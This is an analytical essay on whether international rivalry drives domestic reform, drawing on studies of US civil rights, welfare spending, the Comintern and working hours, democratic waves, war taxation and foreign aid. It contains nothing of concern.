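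Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in July 1964, banning segregation in restaurants and hotels and discrimination in employment, and letting the government withhold money from segregated schools. President John F. Kennedy had asked for new laws in a speech on 11 June 1963. He mentioned foreign affairs, reminding listeners that Americans preached freedom around the world and did not ask for whites only when they sent soldiers to Vietnam or West Berlin. But he called the question primarily a moral one, and he gave domestic reasons for acting quickly. He said that events in Birmingham, Alabama, where police had used dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators a month before, had made the demand for equality impossible to ignore, and he warned that frustrated people were taking to the streets and might turn violent.

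The movement's own organizing may therefore explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964 better than competition with the Soviet Union does. Years of local work had produced people willing to go to jail, and their protests disrupted business and frightened politicians. In a 1994 article, the legal historian Michael Klarman argued that the 1954 ruling contributed indirectly, by provoking a white backlash that brought hard-line segregationists to power in the South. Their televised violence against protesters, he argued, turned northern whites in favour of federal civil rights laws.

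The foreign and domestic explanations are partly connected. Dudziak points out that racial conflicts in American towns became world news only because local people had organized, and that the effect on the country's prestige then gave activists more leverage in Washington. The placement laws support this view, because the foreign press lost interest where nobody forced a confrontation. But this view also makes rivalry a secondary cause. The Soviet Union would have had less to publicize if there had been no protesters, who could still have disrupted Birmingham and appealed to northern voters without any foreign rival.

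### Anticommunism against civil rights

Briker and Driver (2022), in *Brown and Red*, show that many Americans, in the North as well as the South, considered Jim Crow necessary to the fight against communism. Segregationists argued that federal power over local schools was a step towards communism, that integration would divide the country while it faced an enemy, and that mixed classrooms would lead to mixed marriages and national decline.

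Segregationists believed that Black southerners were content, and anticommunism let them blame communist agitators when Black southerners kept suing. Before 1954, at least one federal judge invoked anticommunism in rejecting a challenge to segregation. The southern campaign against *Brown v. Board of Education*, "massive resistance", took its name from "massive retaliation", the American threat to answer Soviet aggression with nuclear weapons.

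Some of these people were well placed to judge the national interest. James Byrnes was Truman's secretary of state when his deputy, Acheson, wrote the 1946 letter. As governor of South Carolina, one of the states whose schools were before the Court in 1954, Byrnes defended segregation and linked it to anticommunism. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, also connected the two. Governor Herman Talmadge of Georgia dismissed the State Department's argument in a popular book by asking, "Who cares what Pravda prints?"

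For some people, these Cold War arguments were certainly a pretext. Briker and Driver accept that segregationists put segregation first, but think that many had worked out sincere theories of how integration would help the Soviet Union. They also find that southern politicians linked civil rights to communism before the Cold War began. The same foreign threat gave both sides arguments, and most people probably adopted the one that suited what they already wanted. Diplomats answered to foreigners, while governors answered to white voters. What each group had to gain, rather than the Cold War alone, explains why the integrationist argument prevailed in the Justice Department and the segregationist one in southern legislatures.

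Anticommunism also damaged the movement directly. In 1951 the Civil Rights Congress, a left-wing organization, accused the United States of genocide in a petition to the United Nations that documented 153 killings. When the group's secretary, William Patterson, returned from presenting the petition in Paris, the government seized his passport, saying that further travel was against the country's interest. Employers blacklisted Robeson as a communist, though he apparently never joined the party. In 1950 the NAACP ordered its board to expel any branch that came under Communist control.

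The historian Carol Anderson argues that such pressure made the NAACP give up a broad human rights programme, including health care, housing and jobs, for a narrower one of legal equality. Dudziak largely accepts that the movement was harmed. In her view, the Cold War gave it leverage only within narrow limits, and the government punished people who went beyond them. The government therefore often silenced the activists who had embarrassed the United States most abroad, which made the foreign pressure on Washington weaker than it might have been.

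### Wars, gains and retreats

The political scientists Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith, in *The Unsteady March*, extend the argument to all of American history. They claim that Black Americans have made substantial gains only when three things coincided: a large war that required Black soldiers and workers, an enemy against whom leaders justified the war in egalitarian terms, and a protest movement strong enough to hold leaders to those words. They find this combination in the Revolution, the Civil War and the long period from 1941 to 1968. The gains came in bursts of ten to fifteen years, followed by sixty to seventy-five years of stagnation or decline.

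The Civil War fits the pattern best. The Union probably could not have won without Black soldiers, and the constitutional amendments that followed ended slavery and promised equal citizenship. The modern period fits less well. It lasted 27 years, about twice the expected length of a burst, and its two main laws came in 1964 and 1965, two decades after its only fully mobilized war. In that war, the Second World War, Americans fought an enemy that stood for racial hierarchy, but their own government interned Japanese Americans.

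The First World War is a harder case for Klinkner and Smith. Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served, President Woodrow Wilson said the aim was to make the world safe for democracy, and the NAACP was already eight years old when the United States entered the war. Yet after the war white mobs attacked Black veterans and neighbourhoods, and segregation stayed in place for decades. This does not refute Klinkner and Smith, who say only that progress has never come without the three conditions. They might add that the NAACP was still too weak in 1918, but they would then need a way to measure its strength other than by whether it succeeded. They have three periods of reform to compare and no test beyond their own reading of the history, and they call their answer "only suggestive".

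The retreats after each war show that political rights depended on the emergency more than freedom from bondage did. After the Revolution, the northern states began abolishing slavery, but it spread across the South. After the Civil War, slavery did not return, but by the early twentieth century southern states had taken the vote from most Black men and built Jim Crow. Prussia's peasants likewise kept their personal freedom after Napoleon's fall, but the king withheld the constitution he had promised.

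The latest retreat from integration does not fit the Cold War explanation well. Bell thought that Black and white interests were already diverging in the 1970s. In 1974 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to combine a mostly Black city school district with its white suburbs, which protected white families who had moved out. The Soviet Union would last another seventeen years and was still competing with the United States in Africa. If that rivalry had been driving integration, it should have continued to do so. Dudziak's account fits better, because she suggested that the government's commitment might have weakened as it met its foreign policy aims.

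Klinkner and Smith feared that the end of the Cold War would remove the remaining pressure for equality, though they also thought that past victories had made discrimination harder to defend. The record since then is mixed. In 2013 the Supreme Court disabled the part of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 that required certain states, most of them southern, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. But more than thirty years after the Soviet propaganda stopped, no state has gone back to segregating restaurants or schools by law.

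## Statistical studies: rivalry and the welfare state

Communist governments promised every worker a job, free medical care and a pension, and their propaganda contrasted this with unemployment in the West. Western governments therefore had a reason to show that workers would be looked after under capitalism too. In a 1990 essay the historian Eric Hobsbawm, a Communist for most of his life, wrote that whatever Stalin had done to the Russians, "he was good for the common people in the West". Hobsbawm argued that fear had produced everything that made Western democracy worth living in, including social security, rising wages and full employment.

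Hobsbawm grouped together fear of the workers, fear of Soviet communism as an alternative that might spread, and fear of capitalism's own instability. Only the fear of communism involves a rival state, and even that could mean fear of the Soviet Union or of Communists at home.

The welfare state is a less clear-cut moral reform than the end of serfdom, though by most standards it is seriously wrong to leave people destitute when they fall ill or grow old. The welfare state is easier to study statistically, because governments record their spending on it every year.

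### A race in social spending

Obinger and Schmitt (2011) describe *Guns and Butter* as the first statistical test of the idea. They studied 16 West European countries and five in the Soviet bloc (the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria) from 1961 to 1989, leaving out East Germany and Romania for lack of data on the 1960s. For each country they measured spending on pensions, medical care, unemployment pay and similar benefits as a share of national output, and tried to explain the yearly changes in that share.

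If the blocs were racing, a country's spending should have grown faster after spending grew in the rival bloc. Obinger and Schmitt measured this with a spatial lag, which is an average of what some other group of countries did. For Austria in 1975, the lag is the average change in social spending across the five communist countries in 1974. For Poland in 1975, it is the average change across the 16 Western ones. In simplified form, the model is:

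change in a country's spending = ρ × spatial lag + effect of other causes

The coefficient ρ measures how closely a country's social spending follows the other bloc's, after accounting for other factors including the country's income, economic growth, share of old people and previous spending. Obinger and Schmitt estimate ρ at 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.10. If the communist countries raised social spending by an average of one percentage point of output, the model predicts that Austria would spend 0.28 points more the following year than it otherwise would have.

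That figure covers both blocs and the whole period. The table breaks it down, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Period | ρ, all 21 countries | ρ, 16 Western countries only |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–89 | 0.28 (0.10) | 0.06 (0.06) |
| 1960s | −0.15 (0.25) | −0.31 (0.27) |
| 1970s | 0.48 (0.15) | 0.76 (0.25) |
| 1980s | 0.22 (0.13) | 0.10 (0.14) |

Over the whole period, Western spending did not detectably follow communist spending; it did so only in the 1970s. Obinger and Schmitt suggest that the blocs competed mainly by military means in the 1960s, and that détente shifted the competition towards social policy in the 1970s. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They did not estimate the effect for the East separately. However, because they found almost no effect in the West alone over the whole period, the result for all 21 countries probably reflects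 communist governments following the West more than the reverse.

Obinger and Schmitt also expected rivalry to matter most near the Iron Curtain, where people could watch the other side's television. They tested this by giving more weight to countries whose capitals were closer together, but this did not improve the model's fit. Western countries with large Communist parties did not respond more strongly to spending in the East either.

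The standard error also understates the uncertainty of the 1970s result. In a given year the lag has the same value for every Western country, because all of them face the same five communist countries. The estimate for the decade therefore depends on about ten yearly averages from the East, not on 16 separate national tests. Anything that raised spending in both blocs at about the same time could produce the same result. Obinger and Schmitt checked the most likely causes, the two oil crises and a common upward trend, and the effect remained after both.

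There is a larger mismatch with Hobsbawm's claim. The model can detect a race, in which one side responds to the other's latest move. Hobsbawm was describing a standing fear, which could have raised Western spending every year regardless of what Poland or Bulgaria had just done. That steady effect would not show up in ρ. The figures also begin in 1961, after the years of greatest fear.

For those earlier years the evidence comes from historians. In a chapter of *The Generosity of Social Policies in Socialist and Post-Socialist States* (Heinrich, Kaminska and colleagues, 2025), Obinger describes a Europe with ruined cities and recent mass unemployment, where Communists sat in several Western governments until 1947 or 1948 and pressed for social reform. Politicians openly treated welfare as a weapon, and the German Social Democrat Ludwig Preller said in 1952 that in the Cold War "it is welfare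 state generosity that marshals the biggest battalions". Preller would have wanted a bigger welfare state anyway, but the threat gave him an argument that conservatives might accept. Obinger reports that support for the welfare state also grew among Christian Democrats, which matters more because they had been less inclined towards it.

Rivalry also influenced who benefited from the welfare state. In Italy, covert American interference helped keep the Communists out of government from 1948. They became a permanent opposition backed by militant unions, and Obinger thinks this partly explains why Italy protected established workers generously but had no minimum income for everybody else.

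### The threat of revolution in 1919

The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in November 1917 and founded the Communist International, or Comintern, in March 1919 to spread revolution. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, ask whether elites elsewhere responded by making concessions to workers. They use invitations to the Comintern's founding meeting to measure how threatened each country's elites felt. Leon Trotsky invited only radical parties and unions in January 1919, so an invitation was a sort of expert opinion that a country's workers' movement was revolutionary. It was also a public warning to that country's elites.

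Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive* lists invitations to organizations in 27 countries besides Russia and delegates with voting rights from 14 of them. The researchers then compared each country's legal normal working week for men in industry, allowing for permanent differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in the same year.

Up to 1925, the legal working week was 10.8 hours shorter in invited countries than the model would otherwise predict (t = −4.4, so chance is unlikely to explain it). In countries that sent voting delegates, it was 12.7 hours shorter. Rasmussen and Knutsen found no significant effect when they tested earlier, false invitation dates, such as 1909 or 1916, so the invited countries were probably not just continuing an older trend. The gap later narrowed but was still three to five hours at the end of the 1980s.

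These figures overstate how much time workers gained. Where no law limited hours, Rasmussen and Knutsen assumed a 72-hour week, so a country's first 48-hour law counts as a cut of 24 hours even if its factories had been working 55 hours. The estimate is better understood as a difference in how many countries passed laws. Invited countries were about 41 percentage points more likely to cut the legal week in 1919, and 41% of 24 hours is just under ten hours.

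The results for social transfers are more mixed. In 1925 sick pay lasted 16 to 28 weeks longer in invited countries, and unemployment benefit six to eight weeks longer. Invited countries were also more likely to insure industrial workers against accidents, sickness, old age and other risks, but many had begun doing so before the war. When Rasmussen and Knutsen started the comparison in 1914 and allowed each country its own trend, only the effects on unemployment and accident insurance remained significant.

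Rasmussen and Knutsen's estimate barely changed when they controlled for the share of the population in the armed forces. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that governments were rewarding the people who had fought in the First World War. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland also adopted a 48-hour week in 1919, although they had all stayed out of the war.

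It is harder to rule out that Trotsky invited groups from countries where reform was coming anyway. Rasmussen and Knutsen tried to address this with instrumental variables, as Acemoglu and colleagues had done for French rule in Germany. They predicted the invitations using a manifesto that radical socialists had signed at Zimmerwald, Switzerland, in 1915, before the revolution, and found an effect of 15 to 21 hours. This is too large to be believable, since a first law could yield at most 24 hours. Countries with radical workers' movements in 1915 probably differed in other ways that favoured shorter hours. The evidence outside Europe is also thin, because only groups from the United States, Australia and Japan were invited, and the effect there is not distinguishable from zero.

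### What the Norwegian archives contain

Motives are clearer in Norwegian records. Workers had wanted an eight-hour day since the 1880s, and parliament had rejected it in 1909 and 1915. The industrial company Hydro describes in its own history how workers in Notodden ran out of money before the end of each week and set up councils on the Russian model. Radicals took over the Labour Party in 1918, and it joined the Comintern in 1919. Einar Gerhardsen, who later became prime minister, smuggled emeralds home from the Comintern's 1920 congress.

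Politicians and employers who had resisted reform now accepted it. The head of the main employers' federation admitted that the federation had to go back on some of its old principles, and parliament passed the eight-hour law unanimously in 1919. Parliament also adopted proportional representation, which gave the socialists a fairer share of seats. *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, Rasmussen and Knutsen's shorter account of their work, quotes the Conservative politician Fredrik Stang describing the choice as one between electoral reform and "revolution and civil war".

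Stang was writing in a newspaper to persuade reluctant conservatives, so he had reason to exaggerate, as Alexander II did when he warned the Russian nobles of revolt from below. In 1920 the Conservative prime minister, Otto Halvorsen, said that people were expecting a very hard civil war and set out who should govern if a coup removed the cabinet. This evidence is harder to dismiss, because he did not need to plan a succession to win a vote on working hours. Historians still disagree about whether the Labour Party was preparing a revolution, but this argument requires only that the government believed it was.

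The fear had faded by 1923–24, when Labour left the Comintern and the movement split. The eight-hour day and proportional representation had already passed and survived without it, but plans to bring firms into public ownership, which the government had only promised to study, went no further.

### Revolt at home and rivals abroad

None of this shows a state reforming to compete with another state. Soviet Russia was fighting a civil war in 1919 and had no army near Oslo. The Norwegian elite feared Norwegian workers, just as Austria's rulers feared their own subjects when they abolished serfdom in 1848. The timing of the retreat also points to domestic causes. Norwegian politicians dropped their unfinished plans as the danger at home passed, although the Soviet state was more secure by then than in 1919.

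The revolution in Russia still made the domestic threat more serious. It showed that workers could overthrow a government, and the eight-hour day, one of the Bolsheviks' first measures, gave workers elsewhere a specific demand. Moscow also supplied money and organization. Rasmussen and Knutsen think the gap in working hours lasted for decades partly because the Comintern encouraged the founding of Communist parties, which kept up the pressure. This kind of rivalry is a competition for followers, and it works by increasing the threat rulers face from their own people.

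Obinger and Schmitt studied almost the opposite case. They measured the response to foreign governments' spending and found that the strength of the Communist party at home made no difference to it. The two studies therefore support different parts of Hobsbawm's claim. Without rival states, workers could still threaten revolution, but they would have no foreign example to point to and no foreign sponsor.

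### Divided Germany and divided Korea

Germany and Korea each had a communist and a capitalist government competing for the loyalty of what both regarded as one people, so rivalry was especially likely to shape social policy there. Obinger and Lee (2013) chose the two countries for that reason in *The Cold War and the welfare state in divided Korea and Germany*. They concluded that rivalry influenced social policy through both competition and demarcation, by which a government sets itself apart from its rival. Both came from the government's need to look legitimate.

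Demarcation can also hinder reform, since a government that wants to differ from its rival may reject a good policy because the rival already has it. Obinger and Lee chose the cases where rivalry was most likely to matter, so their finding is weak evidence of how much it mattered in countries such as Ireland or Portugal.

East Germany is the clearest example of competition. Its Labour Code of 1950 introduced a right to work and, in its preamble, condemned unemployment and exploitation in West Germany. Workers rose against the regime in 1953, and according to Obinger, about three million people had left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. By then East Germany was falling behind economically, and from 1971 its new leader, Erich Honecker, spent heavily on housing, child benefits and maternity leave. His colleague Harry Tisch remarked that East Germans wanted their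 own government's social security and safe jobs together with West Germany's department stores.

Torp (2024), in *Kampf der Systeme* ("Struggle of the Systems"), compared pension policy in the two Germanys and found much less rivalry in this area, one of the most expensive parts of the welfare state. Rivalry mattered far more in the East than in the West. In the 1950s both sides constantly compared themselves with each other, but these comparisons then steadily lost importance, faster in the West than in the East. The structure of the pension systems hardly reflected the contest. West Germany designed its pensions to preserve living standards in old age, while East Germany gave good pensions to a politically privileged few and left most pensioners in hardship.

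This fits poorly with the statistical result, which puts the peak of the race in the 1970s. Obinger and Schmitt might reply that East Germany was not in their sample and that other benefits made up for pensions in that decade, as Honecker's programme suggests. Torp's evidence is closer to the actual decisions. The studies still agree on the main point, that the pressure was on the communist governments, because they could not offer free elections and their people could see that the West was richer.

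Even there, rivalry did not produce much justice. The regimes combined benefits with repression and gave police officers and party officials better pensions than ordinary workers. Who gained depended on what the dictatorship needed, much as the Prussian state had protected peasants for the sake of taxes, but only up to a point.

### The United States from Truman to the Great Society

In the United States, fear of communism at first held back social reform. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt promised Americans a "Second Bill of Rights" that would include medical care and protection in old age. Harry Truman asked Congress for national health insurance but never got it, and the American Medical Association fought the plan as socialized medicine. In the volume edited by Heinrich and colleagues, Obinger attributes the failure of Roosevelt's promise partly to the anticommunism of these years. Conservatives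 thought that more welfare would lead to socialism, and the loyalty investigations of the McCarthy era targeted officials who favoured reform. This demarcation resembles the way segregationists used anticommunism against civil rights.

Dover (2004), in *Globalization and the Fate of Post-Cold War Social Welfare*, thinks that the Cold War helped American welfare in the longer run. According to Dover, NSC-68, a 1950 planning paper from the National Security Council, proposed massive cuts in social spending, which people who wanted both "guns and butter" opposed. By the 1960s President Lyndon Johnson was openly trying to pay for both. In 1965 he sent combat troops to Vietnam, and Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, which provide health insurance for the old and the poor, as part of his Great Society programme.

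Dover proposes that powerful people who could have blocked these programmes let them pass because they thought a kinder capitalism would resist communism better. Dover calls this elite consent. It is difficult to test, because people who decline to object leave few documents behind. Dover's paper is a set of hypotheses with a plan for research. It also considers a simpler explanation, that big wars leave governments with more revenue and staff, which they later put to civilian use.

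The timing counts against Dover's argument. American fear of communism peaked around 1950, when Truman's health plan failed. Medicare passed fifteen years later, after the Democrats had won very large majorities in the 1964 election. If rivalry had been the main cause, the expansion should have come earlier. Reform may have become possible when the fear eased and the charge of socialism lost its force. Rivalry led more directly to a narrower reform, the federal student loans that Congress created through the National Defense Education Act in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit.

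The American response to 1917 had been similar. The United States was on Trotsky's list, but Rasmussen and Knutsen record no national law on the working week, unemployment, sickness or pensions there before 1925. They do record new restrictions on immigration, including one aimed at anarchists. Their data leave out union agreements and the laws of individual states, so American workers gained more than this suggests. Still, both times the federal government responded to the fear of communism with repression and did less for workers than most of Western Europe did. Fear makes both concessions and repression more attractive to elites, and these studies do not explain well why some countries relied more on one than the other.

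### After the rival disappeared

If fear of the Soviet bloc had sustained the Western welfare state, the welfare state should have shrunk after 1989. Obinger and Schmitt expected it to become more vulnerable because it had changed from a compromise between communism and unrestrained capitalism into the only alternative to unrestrained capitalism. Some opponents of welfare saw an opportunity. Dover quotes Malcolm S. Forbes, of the business magazine *Forbes*, who wrote in 1993 that "what was tolerable in war is no longer in peacetime" and that the cost of the welfare state was becoming unsustainable. But Forbes would have wanted lower social spending in any case.

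Obinger's 2025 chapter reports that the welfare state survived in the West, though it lost some legitimacy and came under stronger attack from free-market reformers. Governments expanded some benefits and services while cutting others. Spending in the 21 countries had already peaked in the early 1980s, while the Soviet Union still existed. One reason benefits survive, according to Dover, is that programmes create large groups of voters who defend them. The Norwegian eight-hour day also outlasted the fear of revolution.

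Eastern Europe lost much more. The planned economies had guaranteed jobs, and their fall brought mass unemployment and poverty. Competition with the West had enlarged the socialist welfare state, but the communist governments could not afford to match the West in weapons, welfare and consumer goods all at once. They also borrowed from Western lenders to import what their factories could not make. Obinger thinks that this burden contributed to their collapse. The collapse did give people the political rights that welfare benefits had been meant to replace.

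Obinger sees signs of a new Cold War between democracies and autocracies that all have some form of capitalism, and he notes that the autocracies typically provide less social security. If that is right, Western governments have little reason to improve workers' social protection to match their new rivals.

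## Statistical studies: war, world order and the spread of democracy

East Germany spent heavily on housing and child benefits, but its citizens could not vote the government out. Welfare spending is therefore a poor guide to political rights. A better way to test whether rivalry between states drives reform is to compare how many countries held free elections under different distributions of power. If it does, free elections should have been most common when the great powers were competing hardest.

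*Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) makes this comparison for sovereign states from 1820 to 2000. Its main measure is the Polity index, which scores each country on how openly people compete for power and on the limits its rulers face. Boix rescaled the index to run from 0 to 1 and modelled each country's score using its score and income per head ten years earlier. He also included an effect for each country and each year, as Rasmussen and Knutsen did for working hours. The main estimates use 989 observations from 148 countries.

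### Four kinds of world order

Great powers give weaker states money, troops and guarantees, and they care who governs those states. Boix argued that an authoritarian power without a rival prefers dictators, who often owe it their position, and fears that a democracy nearby will encourage opposition among its own subjects. The Holy Alliance of Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed at Troppau in 1820 to reverse revolutions in other states, by force if necessary. Its members helped crush liberal revolts from Naples in 1821 to Hungary in 1849.

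A democratic great power without a rival tends to support democracy abroad. Its own voters favour this, and if a new democracy collapses, no other great power can recruit the revolutionaries who take over. During the Cold War the Soviet Union could recruit them, so Washington backed dictators in many poor countries. It was more willing to support elections in richer countries, where it expected democracy to last. In 1979–80 it feared another Iranian revolution and preferred to keep South Korea's authoritarian government, but in 1987, when the country was much richer, it strongly supported the change to democracy.

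Boix divided the years since 1800 into four international orders and estimated how strongly income was associated with democracy in each. The table gives the coefficients on the logarithm of income, first for all changes in the democracy index and then for increases and decreases separately.

| World order | Years | All changes | Becoming more democratic | Avoiding a loss of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
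| Authoritarian hegemony | 1800–48 | −0.027 | −0.012 | −0.027 |
| Neutral: alliances mix democracies and autocracies | 1849–1917 | 0.081 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Polarized: hostile ideological blocs | 1933–90 | 0.104 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| Democratic: every great power is a democracy | 1918–32, 1991–2000 | 0.172 | 0.096 | 0.060 |

Doubling a country's income (0.69 times the coefficient) raised the index over the next decade by about 0.12 under a democratic order, by 0.07 under a polarized order, and not at all under the Holy Alliance. The democratic and polarized coefficients differ by 0.068, with a standard error of 0.032, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but it is smaller than Boix suggests. He writes that a rise in income from $1,000 to $12,000 adds 0.5 to the index under a democratic order and only 0.15 under a neutral or polarized one. His coefficients give 0.43 under a democratic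 order, 0.26 under a polarized one and 0.20 under a neutral one.

The last column shows that rich democracies were almost as safe during the Cold War as under a democratic order. Rivalry between the blocs mainly kept dictatorships from becoming democracies. Of 70 countries that were not democracies in 1960, 54 were still under authoritarian rule in 1990, and five of the 16 that changed did so directly after the Soviet collapse. The share of countries that were democracies stayed between 30% and 40% over those decades, then rose to almost two-thirds by the end of the century. The Cold War figure is lower partly because many poor new states joined the count after 1960, but the pattern holds among countries with similar incomes. Three-quarters of countries with incomes above $3,000 a head were democracies between the world wars, compared with less than half during the Cold War.

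Outside the Cold War, countries allied with the United States were more likely to become democracies and to remain democratic. During the Cold War, the effect of an American alliance on remaining democratic was slightly negative (0.074 minus 0.120). Soviet control lowered a country's democracy index by almost 0.2 whatever its income. Boix accounted for this separately, so his results do not simply reflect Eastern Europe's release from Soviet control.

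The study's weakness is that it covers only four world orders. The only authoritarian hegemony came at the start of the period, when democracy hardly existed outside a few Swiss cantons and some north-eastern American states. When Boix analyzed 1800–49 separately, he had 74 observations, and the coefficient on income was 0.339 with a standard error of 0.346, so income could have had a large effect then or none. His data include only a decade of American dominance. He also scored the four orders from −2 to 1 and estimated that each step towards the democratic end raised the index by 0.037. But all countries have the same score in any given year, so the year effects should already absorb it, and he acknowledges that this is a problem for some of his variables. It does not affect the estimates in the table, because income differs between countries in the same year.

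The index also misses much of what counts as moral reform, since Alexander II could free the serfs without holding an election. Boix checked his results with a second measure that requires free elections and the vote for at least half of men, so a country can qualify as a democracy while denying the vote to all women and a racial minority. The neutral order has a middling record in his table, but during that period Russia ended serfdom, the United States ended slavery and Japan abolished judicial torture.

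### Sudden changes in who is strongest

Democracy spread abruptly in the early 1920s, the late 1940s and the 1990s, each time just after one group of great powers had collapsed or lost a war. Gunitsky (2014) argues in *From Shocks to Waves* that abrupt shifts of power among the leading states set off waves of domestic reform elsewhere, whether democratic, fascist or communist.

Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22*, discuss the book that grew out of this work and describe how a rising power's institutions spread. The power can impose them, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945, or offer rewards for adopting them, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan, its programme of aid for rebuilding Europe. Other countries may also copy a power because it has just succeeded. Many Europeans copied American democracy after the First World War,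 although Washington did little to encourage them. In the 1930s, when the Depression had discredited the American model and Germany seemed to be recovering, governments and movements in other countries imitated the Nazis.

*Theory of International Politics* predicted that states would copy successful states, above all in weapons, but it was unclear whether they would also copy laws. These waves are good evidence that they do, though they copy whichever power is winning.

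The statistical test uses each leading state's share of the great powers' combined strength, measured by an index of population, industry and armed forces. *Robustness Checks*, a set of supplementary tables for 1900–2000, reports how other countries' democracy scores, which run from −10 to 10, changed after five years in which that share rose. The coefficient is 11.7 for the United States (standard error 1.8), −31.1 for Nazi Germany (12.5) and −23.7 for the Soviet Union (4.4). If the share runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the figures suggests, an American gain of one percentage point a year for five years went with a rise of 0.12 points in the average country's score.

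The German estimate is fragile because it rests on about 520 observations and could be due to chance in a version that controls for each country's score in the previous year. Like Obinger and Schmitt's study of social spending, all three estimates also rest on few events. The nearly 7,000 observations contain only about a hundred separate changes in power, and few of those were large.

Kyle Lascurettes, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, raises a harder objection about 1989. On the index that Gunitsky uses, the Soviet Union was stronger than the United States in the mid-1980s and lost most of its strength between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments had begun to fall. The wave of democratization may therefore have caused the shock. Gunitsky replies that he is willing to accept that Soviet reforms caused the shock, since other countries responded to it much as they had to earlier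 shocks. He adds that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, was trying to save communism by modernizing it.

That concession helps the claim that rivalry drives reform. Gorbachev's programme looks like a defensive reform by a state that was losing a contest, and David Edelstein, the other reviewer, lists American economic, military and political pressure among the causes of the Soviet collapse. If he is right, superpower competition blocked democracy in client states for forty years and then helped to bring about the largest wave of democratization by wearing down the Soviet Union. How much of the Soviet collapse was due to American pressure is a separate dispute that voting data cannot settle.

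Many of the gains did not last, and reversals clustered in the 1930s and 1950s. Gunitsky argues that gains are lost because the victor loses interest, the alliance of groups that brought down the old regime falls apart, dictators learn how to resist, and the first enthusiasm fades in countries that never had the conditions for democracy. Lascurettes thinks most of these causes should apply to any kind of regime. Gunitsky answers that outside armies ended the fascist wave and force held the communist one in place, so neither could decay in the same way.

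*Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (Gunitsky, 2018) counts thirteen democratic waves in more than two centuries and attributes some of them to links between neighbouring countries rather than to changes among the leading powers. Similarly, when Boix allowed for the share of democracies on a country's own continent, the estimated effect of authoritarian and neutral international orders on transitions shrank by about a third.

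### Mass war, taxes and the vote

War might also widen rights at home, because governments need the people they conscript. Taxes on the rich are a convenient way to study this, since top rates are recorded for many countries. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that scholars had attributed these taxes to the spread of the vote and the rise of workers' parties and overlooked mass warfare. According to Michigan Radio (2015), they collected two centuries of tax data from 20 countries and found that governments had seldom taxed the rich very heavily except during a mass war.

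Scheve and Stasavage explain wartime taxes on the rich as a matter of fairness. Once the state had conscripted poor men's labour, campaigners could demand that it conscript rich men's wealth. According to EuropeNow's review of their later book, *Taxing the Rich*, they found little evidence that democratization raised these taxes. As memories of the world wars faded, supporters of the taxes increasingly had to defend them. The taxes outlasted the pressure behind them less well than the abolition of serfdom did, because a parliament can cut a tax rate in any budget.

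Governments also borrow to fight wars, and some came out of the world wars owing more than 150% of national output. In the simple model in Tchaouchev's *The Costs of War* (2025), parties that have to repay a debt tax whichever class yields the most revenue for each vote lost, which in a very unequal society is usually the rich. Taxes on the rich could therefore rise after a war even if nobody cared about fairness.

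To separate the two explanations, Tchaouchev compared constituencies, which shared the same national debt but had different death rates. He located the homes of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War and estimated death rates among conscripts in 509 parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. For each extra percentage point in the death rate, left-wing parties gained 0.47 percentage points of the vote in the general elections from 1918 to 1935. A rise of about three points in the death rate would have given them 91 more seats over the period.

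Members of parliament from constituencies with more war deaths were also more likely to support taxes on the rich in 424 votes in the House of Commons. The link was strongest among Conservatives, who traditionally opposed such taxes. In one of those debates, in April 1920, the MP Jack Lawson asked whether the masses would have to "pay in money as they have paid largely in blood and tears". Tchaouchev thinks the deaths and the need for revenue probably both mattered.

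Wartime sacrifice does not always help the left or the poor. A study of Italy that Tchaouchev cites also links war deaths to support for socialists, but one of Germany links them to support for the extreme right. Dorr and Shin (2021), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, examined up to 18 countries from the late nineteenth century on and concluded that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where the rich lack the resources to prevent it. Like Levy's work on military service and civic rights, this suggests that conscripts need political strength of their own to win concessions in return for their service.

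The evidence on the vote itself is more ambiguous. Britain gave it to all adult men and most women over 30 in 1918, which fits the idea of a reward for service. But France, which had lost a larger share of its men, did not let women vote until 1944, while the neutral Netherlands and Sweden both decided to do so in 1919. The example of neighbours or fear of revolution, the cause Baker stresses, could explain the Dutch and Swedish decisions. The two bursts of democratization after the world wars cannot show how much was a reward for soldiers' service and how much was due to the victors' encouragement. The third burst, in the 1990s, did not follow a mass war.

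### Aid and the threat to withdraw it

Foreign donors can ask for elections in return for money, much as Western powers once asked for new legal codes in return for closing their consular courts. The demand works only if the recipient believes the donor would stop paying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor values democracy in a client state at 3 and the client's loyalty at 10. If cutting off aid would create a 0.5 probability of losing the client to a rival, the donor's expected loss is 5, which is more than democracy is worth to it, so the client can ignore the threat. If no rival is competing for the client and the probability is 0.05, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the threat becomes believable.

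Dunning (2004) argues in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* that Western donors' demands for democratic reform in Africa lacked credibility during the Cold War, because donors had strategic reasons to keep their clients, and that the Soviet collapse made those demands more effective. He reanalyzed an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997 and found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy only after the Cold War. Ethiopia had exploited the same weakness in outside pressure for reform in the 1920s, when France shielded it from criticism over slavery.

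*Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) reaches a compatible result for non-democratic aid recipients in general between 1973 and 2010. On average, aid made democratic change less likely during the Cold War but not afterwards, although autocracies of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change. So the end of the Soviet threat did not make donors principled everywhere. Boix similarly notes that Washington kept supporting most authoritarian governments in the Middle East after the Berlin Wall fell.

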